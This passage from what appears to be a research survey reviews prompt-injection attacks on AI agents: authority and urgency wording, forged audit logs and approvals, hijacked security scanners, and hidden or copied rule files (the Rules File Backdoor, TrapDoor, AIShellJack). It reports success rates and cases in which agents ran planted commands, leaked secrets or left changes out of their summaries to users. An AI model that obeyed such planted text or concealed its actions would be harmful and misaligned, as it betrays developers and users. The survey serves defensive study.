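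Urgency added nothing when compared with an equally clear calm request. A direct request to save the text, with no urgency, did at least as well as the urgent one on all three models, with rates of 97.5%, 95.8% and 24.2%. The plain note may have failed because it did not clearly ask for anything, so comparing it with the urgent request does not isolate the effect of urgency.

Stronger claims of authority do not always work better either. As part of fitting a defence, *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) tested instructions with four levels of claimed authority: none, soft, firm, and an explicit claim to replace earlier instructions. On gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, the success rate rose with each level. On Gemma-4-31B and GLM-4.5-Air, it peaked with firm claims, at 67.4% and 57.6% respectively. The explicit claim had the lowest success rate of the four on GLM-4.5-Air, at 38.2%. On Gemma-4-31B,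 it failed in all 72 attempts to change the details of an otherwise legitimate action.

*Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) reports a similar comparison for instructions hidden in text. Adding an explicit order to ignore earlier instructions lowered compliance from 32.0% to 23.9% on Claude Opus and from 11.8% to 6.1% on GPT-5.2, but raised it from 43.7% to 59.6% on Claude Sonnet. The paper suggests that training taught some models to recognise the language of an attack, while the commanding tone may have strengthened Sonnet's tendency to follow instructions.

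Severe warnings worked better than mild ones in ClawSafety, but they differed in how much danger they described, which is separate from how much authority the writer claimed. A fair test of safety advice would vary danger and authority independently. It would also include moderate wording, because a model that rejects a crude order may still accept a measured one.

### Routine requirements and overt requests

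An instruction can also succeed by looking too ordinary to need authority. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, gave an agent a fake secret, told it to protect the secret and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained instructions meant to make the agent send the secret to an outside server. Some versions used open requests or familiar tricks. Others presented the leak as a technical requirement of the task or made the outside server look like the approved one.

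GPT-4o never leaked the secret in 200 trials with the overt wording. It leaked the secret in 40% of 160 trials with the reworded set, even though that set included a version without the new framing, which never worked. Five of the six models tested showed a large gap between the two wordings. Mistral 7B, the exception, leaked in about a quarter of trials with either one. All six are older models, and four are small open models.

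One of the overt versions invoked an IT audit and urgency. It failed in all 20 trials on each of Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. Rashidi measured a 60% success rate for authority on GPT-4o-mini, but the tasks, harms and exact wording all differed. Wording alone can change the result. When Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of one successful idea, success on GPT-4o ranged from 0% to 100%. They also wrote 13 new pages around other ideas, and none worked in a total of 130 trials. The audit result therefore applies only to the page tested, and another audit page might do better.

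Rahman and Kim then removed the rule that told GPT-4o to protect the secret. The success rate of the reworded attacks rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%, which is within the variation they saw between identical runs, and the overt attacks still failed. They conclude that the reworded attacks worked because the model treated the planted text as part of its task, not because they overcame a refusal. When they separately asked GPT-4o-mini to check pages for instructions to disclose a secret, it flagged all 80 reworded pages and raised no false alarms on clean ones. A model could therefore detect the attack when asked to check for it, at least when its prompt described what to look for.

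A scanner's recommended repair fits the agent's task in the same way, so an attacker who controls the report may gain more from that fit than from alarming language. None of these experiments tested a scanner's report, though. The product around a model may also help it resist attacks. Rahman and Kim tried four attack pages on ChatGPT, including three whose wordings had worked on GPT-4o, and it resisted the attack in all 48 valid trials. They could not tell whether a different model, a filter or something else in the product was responsible.

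### Why the competition's rates answer a different question

The red-teaming competition provides far more data on wording than any of these experiments. Dziemian and colleagues used language models to sort the attempts into 27 strategies. Success rates ranged from 1.6% for emotional appeals to 4.3% for fabricated reasoning, compared with about 3.2% overall. The table lists the strategies closest to safety advice.

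| Strategy | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Forging the output of a tool or service | 38,100 | 3.7% |
| Impersonating an authority or the user | 111,270 | 3.4% |
| Claiming urgency or an emergency | 64,244 | 3.3% |
| Presenting the action as a necessary step towards the user's goal | 41,416 | 3.1% |

The published example of the last strategy cites a compliance audit, but the category is much broader. Taken at face value, the table suggests that claims of authority and urgency make almost no difference.

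The figures cannot support that conclusion, because participants chose their own models, scenarios and wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that urgency raises an attack's success rate from 1% to 2% against a robust model and from 8% to 10% against a weak one. If nine in ten urgent attempts target the robust model and nine in ten calm attempts target the weak one, urgent attempts succeed 2.8% of the time overall and calm ones 7.3%. Urgency would appear to make attacks less successful, even though it helped against both models.

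The strategies also overlap. The average attempt received about four labels, so many attempts that claimed authority will also have claimed urgency, and one success could count towards both. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so a strategy's success rate may partly reflect the skill of the few people who favoured it. Most scenarios also required the agent to conceal the harmful action, so a wording that led the agent to mention it would usually count as a failure.

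A strategy's success rate in a competition shows how often it worked for motivated people in the mix of situations they chose. A company can use that rate to estimate how its product will fare against determined attackers. Only a controlled comparison can show whether a safety label makes an agent trust an instruction more, because it estimates the effect of the wording itself.

### How recent models perform

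Guo and colleagues also ran one fixed attack text against eight models. The table gives conditional success rates, averaged over the places they tested.

| Model | Coding | Office work | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.2% | 3.8% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.6 | 14.4% | 6.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 19.0% | 21.5% | 0.0% |
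| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 65.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | not tested | 43.6% |

OpenAI's models have improved a lot, with the rate in tool use falling from 43.6% for GPT-4o to 0.3% for GPT-5.4 and zero for GPT-5.6. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model, did worse than the smaller GPT-5-mini in every environment, so newer and more capable models don't always do better. In the coding and office tasks, the Claude models ran on Anthropic's scaffold and the others ran on OpenAI's, which may explain part of the difference between companies.

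A fixed attack text is an easy test for a model trained against similar attacks. In a further experiment, the researchers trained a small attacking model against GPT-4o and then used it on GPT-5.4 without further training. The attacking model succeeded in 33.3% of 30 new test cases in the tool-use environment, where three standard attack texts all failed. GPT-5.4's rate of 0.3% in the table therefore measures its resistance to one text and is weak evidence of how well it would resist an attacker who adapts.

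Wang and colleagues report similar results for newer models. Their system turns existing tests of agents' usefulness into security tests, and an attacking model revises each planted text for up to 12 rounds in response to what the agent does. In a simulated set of consumer apps, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 were more robust than the other models tested, but attacks on each still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Against DeepSeek V4 Flash without added defences, 50.0% of attacks succeeded. The tasks and harmful goals differ from those of Guo and colleagues, so adaptation does not explain all of the gap between Sonnet 5's near-zero rates in their tests and its rate here. The gap is still large enough that a near-zero score on fixed text should not count as immunity.

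Even the adaptive test leaves out an important form of bad safety advice, false reports from a scanner. Wang and colleagues count a planted text as an injection only if it goes beyond what its owner is entitled to claim or decide. A job applicant may describe their own qualifications, truthfully or not, but may not tell the agent to hire them. A scanner's operator is entitled to report flaws, so a report that falsely calls a sound package dangerous would be ordinary data manipulation, and an agent that removed the package would not add to the attack success rate.

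## Forged audit records and security tools that repeat hostile text

Attackers have altered a security scanner's code, as in the two compromises of Trivy, but false safety advice can also reach an agent when every tool is intact. Someone can forge a record that looks like a tool's result, such as an audit log stating that some code has passed review, or plant hostile text where a genuine tool will read it and repeat it in its report. A signature check could expose the forged log, because no auditor issued it, but would pass the report containing the hostile text, because the tool did produce it.

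### A false audit log beside harmful code

Coding agents often work on projects written by strangers, who can include any record they like. In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a system that hides harmful code in real open-source projects and tests whether a coding agent runs it during an ordinary job, such as fixing a bug. They divided 136 projects among four scaffolds, each with its own model, and tried to cause four kinds of harm. Software then checked for effects such as planted secrets arriving in the attacker's mailbox.

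The system found a version that worked for 384 of 536 combinations of project and harm, or 71.6%.

| Scaffold and model | Leak secrets | Delete files | Alter security settings | Add a backdoor | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's scaffold, V4-Flash | 76% | 44% | 85% | 94% | 75.0% |
| OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 | 61% | 45% | 94% | 91% | 73.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 85% | 65% | 97% | 73.1% |
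| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 41% | 44% | 74% | 100% | 64.7% |
| All four | 56% | 55% | 79% | 96% | 71.6% |

These rates are for a persistent attacker. The system tried several disguises at once and, if they all failed, used the agent's objections to write new ones. It ran about 3,900 trials, roughly seven per combination, so the success rate for any single disguised project was lower.

Yang and colleagues also replayed the 384 successful projects on other models. On Claude Code, 25.5% of them worked against Claude Opus 5. On Codex, 63.5% worked against GPT-5.6 Sol, although about a quarter of the projects came from attacks on the related GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-5.6 had almost never followed the fixed instruction that Guo and colleagues planted in coding projects, but this attack only required the agent to run the project without noticing the harmful code, not to follow an instruction.

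One successful attack used a project with harmful code in a folder whose name suggested security, and a forged audit log that recorded the code as having passed review. The user had asked the agent to fix a startup fault. The agent fixed it, started the program to check the repair, saw the normal startup message and finished the job. By then the hidden code had sent out the planted secrets.

Yang and colleagues think that the folder's name led the agent to see the code as protective, and that the log made it look as if someone had already checked the code. They inferred this from the outcome and did not run the same project without the log or with a different folder name. Their account also does not show that the agent ever opened the log.

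A previous version also placed the code in a security component, and the agent objected to it. The version that worked added the audit log and gave the code a more consistent cover story across the project's files. Either change could have made the difference, or the agent might have looked less closely that time.

### Forged approvals and forged checks

False audit comments did not significantly sway the code-review models in Thornton's experiment, but those models were asked to judge the code. The agent in the audit-log case was fixing a fault, so it had less reason to examine a part of the project that seemed to work. A forged audit may therefore help an attacker most when nobody has asked the agent for an audit, though no experiment has compared the two situations directly.

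*Compaction Laundering* (2026) tested forged messages on an agent that had already audited a script and refused to run it. When a conversation becomes too long, many scaffolds have a model summarise the older part, and the agent continues from the summary. A forged message can lose the signs of where it came from when it is summarised. The attacker forged the user's approval, the agent's own statement that it had checked the script, or both. The most elaborate version also included a fabricated tool result showing that the file was unchanged.

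The agent's real audit mostly outweighed the forgeries. The summaries kept its concerns and included a note that a user's approval does not make a file safe. The agent executed the script in only one run, on one of the two models, and that run used the most elaborate forgery. *Compaction Laundering* explains this by distinguishing authorisation from verification. The model writing the summary cannot check whether a user approved something, so it may keep a forged approval simply because it is labelled as one. It can, however, check a forged claim that the script is safe against what the agent found when it read the script. The agent in the audit-log case had no earlier finding to compare with the log.

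A better test of forged records would add them to a project one at a time. *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?* (2026) describes such a design for research software, comparing unmodified copies of six projects with copies that add one trust signal or one combination of signals. Some signals are genuine and others are deliberately mismatched, such as a signature from an identity that the project does not list. An assistant that only looks for a signature would treat the genuine and mismatched copies alike, while one that verifies the signature would reject the mismatched copy.

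Simpler tasks show how strongly a false claim of verification can affect a model. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort news articles by topic. They added a note to each article that gave a wrong topic and claimed editors had verified it. In the main test, the note changed the answer to that topic in 60% of cases on GPT-6 Luna, 26% on Kimi K3 and 23% on Qwen3.8-Flash. When the note also said the topic was certain, the rate was 99% to 100% on all three.

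Both notes claimed verification, so the comparison measures only the effect of the extra insistence. The insistent note also made the wrong answers look reliable. Yao and colleagues tested an alarm for low-confidence answers, set so that about 5% of ordinary articles would trigger it. In the main test, it missed at least 99% of the wrong answers that the insistent note caused. A program that accepts a model's verdict when the model's confidence is high would have accepted nearly all of them.

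### Security agents that act on what they scan

A conventional web scanner sends requests to a site and compares the responses with known patterns of weakness. *AI-powered scanner vulnerabilities*, a teaching page from the web security company PortSwigger, explains that a scanner built on a language model instead reads each page for meaning and uses what it has read to decide what to test next. Text on the page can therefore influence the scanner's actions.

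Suppose a company runs such a scanner on its own online shop, and the scanner reads a product review in which an attacker has left instructions. If the model treats those instructions as part of its plan, the scanner may delete an account, change a setting or copy private data into a public comment. The attacker could not do any of this directly, but the scanner can because it often runs inside the company's network, logged in as a user. This is another example of the confused deputy problem.

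PortSwigger also teaches that claims of authority and urgency make such instructions more likely to work. It gives no measurements, and controlled tests have produced mixed results.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, attacked an agent of this kind built with CAI, an open framework for agents that look for security flaws and try to exploit them. In their main demonstration, the agent inspected a web server that the attacker controlled. A page on the server presented a harmful command as evidence of a vulnerability. The agent reported that it had found a flaw, worked out what the command did and prepared to run it. The researchers then stopped the test. Running the command would have given the attacker control of the agent's own machine.

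The agent's job made this mistake easy. A security tester is supposed to find suspicious commands and try them out, so the attack looked like a successful result. An agent that summarises web pages would have had less reason to run a command it found there.

Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning tried 14 attacks ten times each on a security agent without their new defences, and 128 of the 140 attempts succeeded (91.4%), with rates from 70% to 100% across seven categories of attack. Their introduction gives the success rate as 100%, which is correct only in the sense that each attack worked at least once. With the new defences, none of 140 attempts succeeded, but the defences had been built to stop these attacks. The results cover a single framework, which Mayoral-Vilches's company develops, so they do not show how often other security agents would fail.

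A scanner can also pass on hostile text without doing anything harmful itself. Scanners commonly quote part of a page as evidence for a finding, and even one with no language model can do this. If a coding agent then reads the report, it receives the attacker's words as the output of a respected tool. Anthropic's guidance that Claude may reasonably trust a well-established programming tool makes sense for the scanner's own conclusions, but not for the attacker's text quoted in the report.

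### Whether labels marking text as data backfire

CAI already labeled tool output with an instruction to treat it as data. Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning write that the model "paradoxically interprets this as validation of the content's trustworthiness". If they are right, this common precaution would make hostile text more dangerous.

Their experiments do not show this. The label did not stop the attacks, but testing whether it helped them would have required running the same attacks without it, and the researchers report no such comparison. They also quote no output in which the agent gave the label as a reason for trusting the page. Their own defence wraps outside content in a very similar label, which they credit with keeping the model from reading that content as instructions. But they tested the defence as a whole, so its success does not show what the label contributed.

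Later work provides better evidence that one kind of label can backfire. Gros and Gleave (2026), in *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, studied models that grade or compare answers written by other models. OpenAI's rules give tool messages no authority, so the researchers expected a grader to be harder to manipulate if it received the untrusted answer as a tool result. They tested seven models on three tasks, using an automated attacker to search for text that would win a good grade. Presenting the answer as a tool result clearly raised attack success in 29 of 60 comparisons and clearly lowered it in only one.

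The effect was strongest when the model had to mark a maths answer as right or wrong. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, average attack success rose from 66% when the answer was in the user's message to 91% when it was in a tool result. On GPT-5.4, a warning not to trust the answer kept attack success to 2% with the ordinary layout, but attacks succeeded 63% of the time when the answer was in a tool result, even with warnings in two places.

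Many of the successful texts included a claim that the answer had already been verified. Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn during training to treat tools as a source of truth, which would make such a claim more convincing in a tool result. If so, a model can find a claim more credible because it appears in a tool result, even if the model gives that result no authority.

The experiment tested graders, not security agents. The attacker also searched for new text under each layout, so the rates measure how easily an attacker could find text that worked, not how the same text performed in both. Reasoning may reduce the problem. Attacks replayed on GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning succeeded 27% of the time with the tool layout, compared with 97% under the default settings.

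Explicit warnings have worked better than tool results, but not consistently. Yao and colleagues tested a brief warning that the article was untrusted and a more detailed set of rules with markers around the article. The table shows how often the insistent false note changed the answer. The last two systems return only a choice and its probabilities.

| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Rules and markers |
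|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 99% | 33% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Jev 1.14 | 15% | 9% | 3% |

The brief warning had little effect on the first three models in this test, but it reduced the weaker note's success on them by 13 to 22 percentage points. The only sign that the warning backfired was on Jev 1.14, where the weaker note's success rose from 10% to 12% in one run and did not clearly change in another.

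GPT-6 Luna's higher rate under the detailed rules seems to depend on where the rules appeared. GPT-6 Luna received them after the question, while Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash received them in the system message, which carries the developer's instructions. When the researchers moved the same rules to GPT-6 Luna's system message, the rate fell from 33% to 3%. A forged end marker raised the attack's success rate to 89% when the rules followed the question, but the rate was only 4% when the rules were in the system message.

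Spotlighting, a family of methods for marking untrusted text, also had different effects on different models in tests. In *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026), it reduced the success of disguised attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 from 14.4% to 6.7% but made no significant difference on Llama 3.1 8B. *AgentShield* (2026) found that it helped Llama 3.3, did nothing for DeepSeek-V3 and raised attack success on GPT-4o-mini by 3.3 points, though an increase that small could easily be chance.

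Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, offer an explanation for why labels so often fail. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four open models to detect which role label surrounded a piece of text. When they put text in a user's style inside a tool label, the models' internal activity still matched user text far more closely, with average scores of 76% to 88% for "user" and no more than 20% for "tool". In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, attacks succeeded 2% of the time when the planted request scored lowest for "user" and 70% when it scored highest.

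If a model judges the source of a text mainly by its style, it could give a forged audit that reads like a real one some of the same credibility. This is a guess, because Ye and colleagues tested imitations of users and of the model's own reasoning, not of security tools. Their results explain how a model can disregard a label, but not how a label could make the text more persuasive. The claim about CAI may be true of some models, but the evidence for backfiring comes mostly from the graders.

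### Compliance records written from suppliers' documents

Companies have begun using language models to turn suppliers' paperwork into compliance records. A model might read a chemical supplier's data sheet and summarize the hazards, or turn a technical specification into a digital product passport, a structured record that the European Union will soon require for nearly all products sold there. Other people and programs then rely on the record, often without seeing the original document.

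Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested six such tasks: product passports, hazard summaries, maintenance orders, supplier quotes, quality inspections and customs classification. They planted instructions in the source document or at the end of the prompt. The instructions told the model to ignore part of its task, leave something out, change a fact, break the required format or reveal confidential information. The attacks succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials on five models (65.1%).

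Instructions in the source document succeeded 57.0% of the time, and those in the prompt succeeded 73.2% of the time. The 57.0% figure is a better guide to what a dishonest supplier could do, because a supplier controls its own documents but usually doesn't control the customer's prompt.

| Model | All instructions | Instructions to change a fact |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.7% | above 83% |
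| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.5% | above 83% |
| Mistral 7B | 83.8% | above 83% |
| GPT-4o | 55.8% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet | 10.7% | 45% |

Most of these models are small or old. The Claude model's version is unclear, because Watson and colleagues list it as Sonnet 4.6 but call it Sonnet 5 in the results. It was vulnerable to false facts, but each of the other four kinds of instruction succeeded 5% of the time or less. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to correct a fact looks like normal work, unlike a request to ignore the task. Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar weakness in ClawSafety, where it rejected two orders from a compliance dashboard but accepted a false finding.

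The 45% may be somewhat too high. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the output contained telltale text, so an attack could have counted as a success even when the model quoted a false value to reject it. In one case, Claude refused to replace a supplier's price with a false one and mentioned the false price in a warning. In another, Claude warned about a leaked confidential reference but repeated the reference in the warning, which did real harm.

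When the model does accept a false value, the resulting record doesn't show that the value came from a planted instruction. A purchasing agent sees only a correctly formatted record from its own company's system. Even if that system is well built and signs the record correctly, the signature confirms only which system wrote the record, and the false value still came from the supplier. Watson and colleagues recommend comparing the facts across several sources, which would help only if the supplier could not have edited all of them.

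## Hidden instructions in shared rule files

A coding agent reads a rule file at the start of every session and treats it as instructions for the whole project, whereas a model reads a supplier's data sheet once, as a document to summarise. A stranger may have written the rule file. In March 2025 the company Pillar Security showed that such a file could contain instructions that human readers would not see. Since then, researchers have measured how often agents follow planted rules, and attackers have begun to plant them.

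### Why developers copy rule files

An agent new to a project doesn't know which libraries the team uses, how it names its files or how it runs its tests. Developers can put this information in a rule file, but writing one takes time, and much of the content is the same for every project built with the same tools, so developers copy rules from each other. *Beyond the Prompt* (2025), a study of the rule files that open-source projects keep for the code editor Cursor, found several community collections of ready-made rules. One collection had more than 33,000 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks, when Liu, Zhao and colleagues took rules from it for an experiment in *Your AI, My Shell* (2025).

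Cursor places rule files at the start of the model's context, which keeps the model's behaviour consistent across sessions. Developers want the agent to treat these files as instructions, because a house style is of little use if the agent can ignore it. The agent gives a copied rule the same authority as one the team wrote.

Few people seem to look at these files again, so a harmful line could stay in one for a long time. *A Study of Cursorrules Files in GitHub Open Source Projects* (Sun, Akhoundali et al., 2026) examined 12,110 rule files in Cursor's older format from 11,427 public projects. Nobody had changed 67.3% of the files since their creation, and 95.8% had only one contributor. Most of the projects were small, and 68.5% had a single maintainer, so the figures are weak evidence about large companies. But even in the projects with several maintainers, nearly a third of the total,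 the rule file usually had only one contributor.

### The Rules File Backdoor

Some characters in a text file have no visible shape. They have legitimate uses, such as controlling the direction of Arabic and Hebrew text, but a web page or editor may show nothing where they appear, so a reviewer sees an ordinary file. The scaffold gives the model the stored characters, so the model can receive text that the reviewer never saw, unless someone first checks the file for invisible characters.

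*New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) disclosed an attack that relies on this gap and named it the Rules File Backdoor. The rule file in the demonstration appeared to ask only for good practice in writing web pages. Invisible text in the file contained an instruction to add a script from an outside site. When the researchers asked Cursor's agent for a simple web page, the page included the script, and the agent's reply did not mention it. GitHub Copilot did the same. If a developer had published the page, the attacker's script would have run in visitors' browsers.

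According to SC Media's *How AI coding assistants could be compromised via rules file*, the hidden text justified the script to the model as necessary to secure the project and required by company policy. Karliner reports no version of the text without these claims, so they may have made no difference.

Karliner also found that the hidden characters stayed invisible on the GitHub page where maintainers approve proposed changes. Maintainers of a public collection could therefore read all the visible text in a poisoned file and still accept it. Anyone who then copied the project would copy the hidden text too. Karliner's own post contains a harmless example, an invisible instruction in its reference list for AI readers to print emoji and tell a joke.

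All this was a demonstration. The researchers wrote the poisoned file themselves, and Karliner names no victims and gives no success rate.

### How the vendors assigned responsibility

Karliner reported the attack to Cursor on 26 February 2025. Cursor replied on 6 March that the risk was the users' responsibility, and maintained that position after receiving a more detailed demonstration. GitHub answered on 12 March that users are responsible for reviewing and accepting what Copilot suggests.

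GitHub's answer relies on the developer reading the generated code. This could have worked in the demonstration, because the script was visible in the finished page, although it would have been easier to miss in a large change. Cursor's answer is harder to defend if it means that users should inspect rule files before loading them, because a user who opened the file in a program that did not display the hidden characters would have found nothing wrong.

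On 1 May 2025, GitHub began showing a warning on its website when a file contains hidden text (GitHub, 2025). GitHub refers readers to Karliner's research and advises them to open the file in an editor that displays hidden characters, then check that they are needed. The warning makes the trick much easier to spot, but it does not block the file. It also can't help a developer who copies rules from another website or whose agent loads a downloaded project directly.

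OpenAI later took a similar position on a related demonstration by NVIDIA, in which a planted AGENTS file led a coding agent to slow down the programs it wrote and leave the change out of its summaries. According to daily.dev, a news site for developers, OpenAI concluded that the risk was not significantly greater than that of a compromised dependency (an outside package that an attacker has tampered with). The comparison is fair when the attacker already has code running on the developer's machine, but it fits a copied rule file less well, because the developer may have run none of the attacker's code and may think of the file as documentation.

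### Malicious rule files found since

Attackers have since used planted rule files in real attacks, and at least one group presented the harmful step as a security measure. The Hacker News (2026) describes TrapDoor, a campaign that began in May 2026 and spread more than 34 malicious packages through three public package registries. Several had names that suggested they were security checkers. Some of the packages left Cursor rule files and CLAUDE.md files on the developer's machine, and the attackers also proposed adding such files to popular AI projects, including LangChain. The files contained hidden instructions for AI assistants to run a "security scan" that looked for the developer's secrets and sent them to the attackers.

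The security company Socket thought the attackers were probably testing whether projects would accept such files as ordinary contributions. The Hacker News doesn't mention any project that accepted one or any agent that ran the scan, so TrapDoor shows what the attackers intended but not whether the method worked.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes a case in which a customer's coding agent did follow a planted AGENTS file. The file was in the customer's Downloads folder and looked like ordinary engineering notes. After reading it, the agent tried to install a package already known to be malicious, but Forever Security's monitoring software stopped the installation before any of the package's code ran. In the company's later tests, OpenAI's Codex carried out the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts, according to *An AGENTS.md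 file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026).

Nobody established how the file reached the customer's machine. The researchers showed that a web page could save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, and about half of their customers run coding agents in that folder. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, so its description of the danger deserves some caution. It also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because an agent that follows an AGENTS file is working as designed, which seems too generous to them. OpenAI's rules give a stray file in a downloads folder less trust than an AGENTS file in the current project, and the agent could at least ask before treating a file in Downloads as part of a project.

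*Beyond source code* (Quintero and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) describes a malicious skill file that Google's VirusTotal service had received. It contained instructions for agents to send out passwords for online services as "maintenance" and not to tell the user, on the grounds that doing so might cause confusion about the security process. The file had circulated for nearly two months without a single detection. Another attacker replaced a project's CLAUDE.md file to mislead an AI code reviewer.

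Some incidents that sound similar work differently. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes the Miasma worm, which used configuration files that editors and package managers execute directly, so it did not need to manipulate a model. fixvibecode's *Your AI Coding Agent Downloaded Malware and You Let It* reports that a Cursor session downloaded and ran password-stealing software after a developer opened an unfamiliar project. It attributes this to the project's configuration but does not make clear whether a rule file was involved.

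None of these cases is known to have started with a poisoned file in a public collection of rules, the route that most concerned Karliner. Such an attack would be hard to notice, because the developer would have installed the file willingly and the harm might appear only in code written weeks later.

### AIShellJack: planted orders to run commands

Karliner's demonstration showed that the attack could work but not how often. Liu and colleagues built a test system, AIShellJack, to measure how often it causes one kind of harm, in which the agent runs a command the developer never asked for.

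The researchers took five rule files from the popular public collection and paired each with a suitable open-source project. They inserted one of 314 instructions into each rule file. The instructions were based on 70 techniques in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do once they reach a computer. They were in plain, visible English, but the researchers had removed words such as "steal" that would reveal their purpose. The system then opened the project in Cursor or GitHub Copilot, asked the agent to tidy up the code according to the rules, and spent up to three minutes recording every command the agent ran.

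When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. Liu and colleagues tested the other combinations on only one project.

| Editor and model, same project | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot, Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.2% |
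| GitHub Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

The often-quoted range of 41% to 84% therefore runs from Copilot with Gemini on one project to Cursor's automatic mode on another. The paper also gives 73.9% in one place for Cursor with Gemini. By either figure, Gemini was far more vulnerable in Cursor than in Copilot, so the software around the model made a large difference.

In a follow-up, *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) blame the fact that the model receives instructions and outside content in a single stream. But this doesn't explain why Copilot resisted more often, and newer models that follow planted text much less also receive both in a single stream.

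These rates need careful reading because the researchers let the agents run commands without asking the developer, ran each test once and used models from mid-2025. They also counted an attack as successful if the agent began the intended action, even if it did not finish, though a manual check of 339 results found that 89.6% of the successful attacks had run in full. The harms varied widely, and many of the milder commands are ones a developer might run on an ordinary day. In Cursor's automatic mode, attempts to make the agent look around the system succeeded 91.1% of the time on average, compared with 55.6% for attempts to send data out.

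In a smaller test on 20 of the instructions, the attack worked in 15 to 19 cases whatever the developer asked for. How the rule file presented the instruction mattered far more. Seventeen of the 20 attacks succeeded when the file made the action compulsory, and none did when it only gave a plausible reason.

Asking the developer to approve each command would have stopped only some of the attacks. In another test, the planted rule was an instruction to put the harmful step into the project's own code, which a developer would routinely run later. The agent did so in 277 of 314 cases.

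### The memory-file experiment

If a rule tells an agent to run a strange command, the command is at least visible in the record of what the agent did. A rule can also lead the agent to leave something out of the code it writes. Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller tested this in October 2026 in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, which calls rule files "memory files".

The researchers used SecRepoBench, a benchmark in which an agent fills in missing code in a real C or C++ program. In these languages, it is largely up to the programmer to check that data fits in the memory set aside for it, and a forgotten check can let an attacker crash or take over the program. The researchers chose 36 tasks, three for each of 12 types of weakness. They ran the tasks with Claude Code using Claude Sonnet 5.5, and with the open scaffold OpenCode using Qwen 3.8 27B and, separately, DeepSeek V4.1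 Flash.

Each agent did every task once without a rule file and once with each of two malicious versions. Both versions contained the argument that internal code should trust the data it receives, because whichever component first lets the data in is responsible for checking it. This was a recommendation in one version and a requirement in the other. Neither version contained a request for a vulnerability or words such as "security" or "attack".

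The researchers then ran the program's ordinary tests on the finished code to see whether it still worked. To test security, they fed it an input known to crash the flawed original and checked whether the new code handled it safely.

The malicious files had no consistent effect. Compared with the runs without a file, the share of secure code changed by between −8 and +6 percentage points, and four of the six changes were improvements. The share of working code changed by at most 8 points and stayed between 80% and 92%. Santos de Moura and colleagues calculate that, with so few tasks, a change of fewer than six tasks could easily be due to chance, and the largest change was three tasks.

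Comparing individual tasks gave the same result. The researchers compared 204 pairs of results, one produced with a malicious file and one without. In 30 pairs, only one result was secure, and these were split evenly, with 15 favoring the code written with the file and 15 the code written without it. If the files had made one result in five insecure, only the code written without the file would have been secure in about 40 pairs. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a very large average effect, but it could have missed a modest one, which would still matter in a rule file that thousands of projects share.

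The conditions favoured the attacker in some ways, because the planted file was the only instruction file in the project and targeted the exact weakness that the task involved. But the security test looked only for that weakness, so it would have missed any other flaw. The experiment also had no harmless rule file for comparison, so it could not show whether the mere presence of a file changes how agents write code.

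These results may differ from AIShellJack's because the two experiments measured different things. An agent tidying up code has no reason to create a user account, so when it does, the planted rule is almost certainly the cause. Agents quite often leave out safety checks on their own, which makes a rule's influence much harder to detect. The models were also more than a year newer than AIShellJack's. Recent models can still write insecure code on request, though. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 usually added an insecure database query when a README contained an instruction to add one. Vague advice to trust internal data may influence models less than a specific request.

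### Why passing tests do not reveal the harm

Suppose a program opens photographs, and each file begins by stating the picture's width. A careful programmer checks that the stated width matches the amount of data that follows. An agent drops this check after reading in a rule file that whatever part of the program received the photograph will already have done it. The team's tests open a dozen normal photographs, which all display correctly because their stated widths are true. The missing check matters only when someone sends a file with a false width, and nobody has written a test for that.

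The agents' results had this pattern whether or not a malicious file was present. Most of the code passed its ordinary tests, but about one pair in seven differed in security. To find the difference, the researchers needed an input already known to cause a crash. A team working on new code has no such input and has to search for one, for instance by feeding the program many malformed files.

### What the agents told the developer

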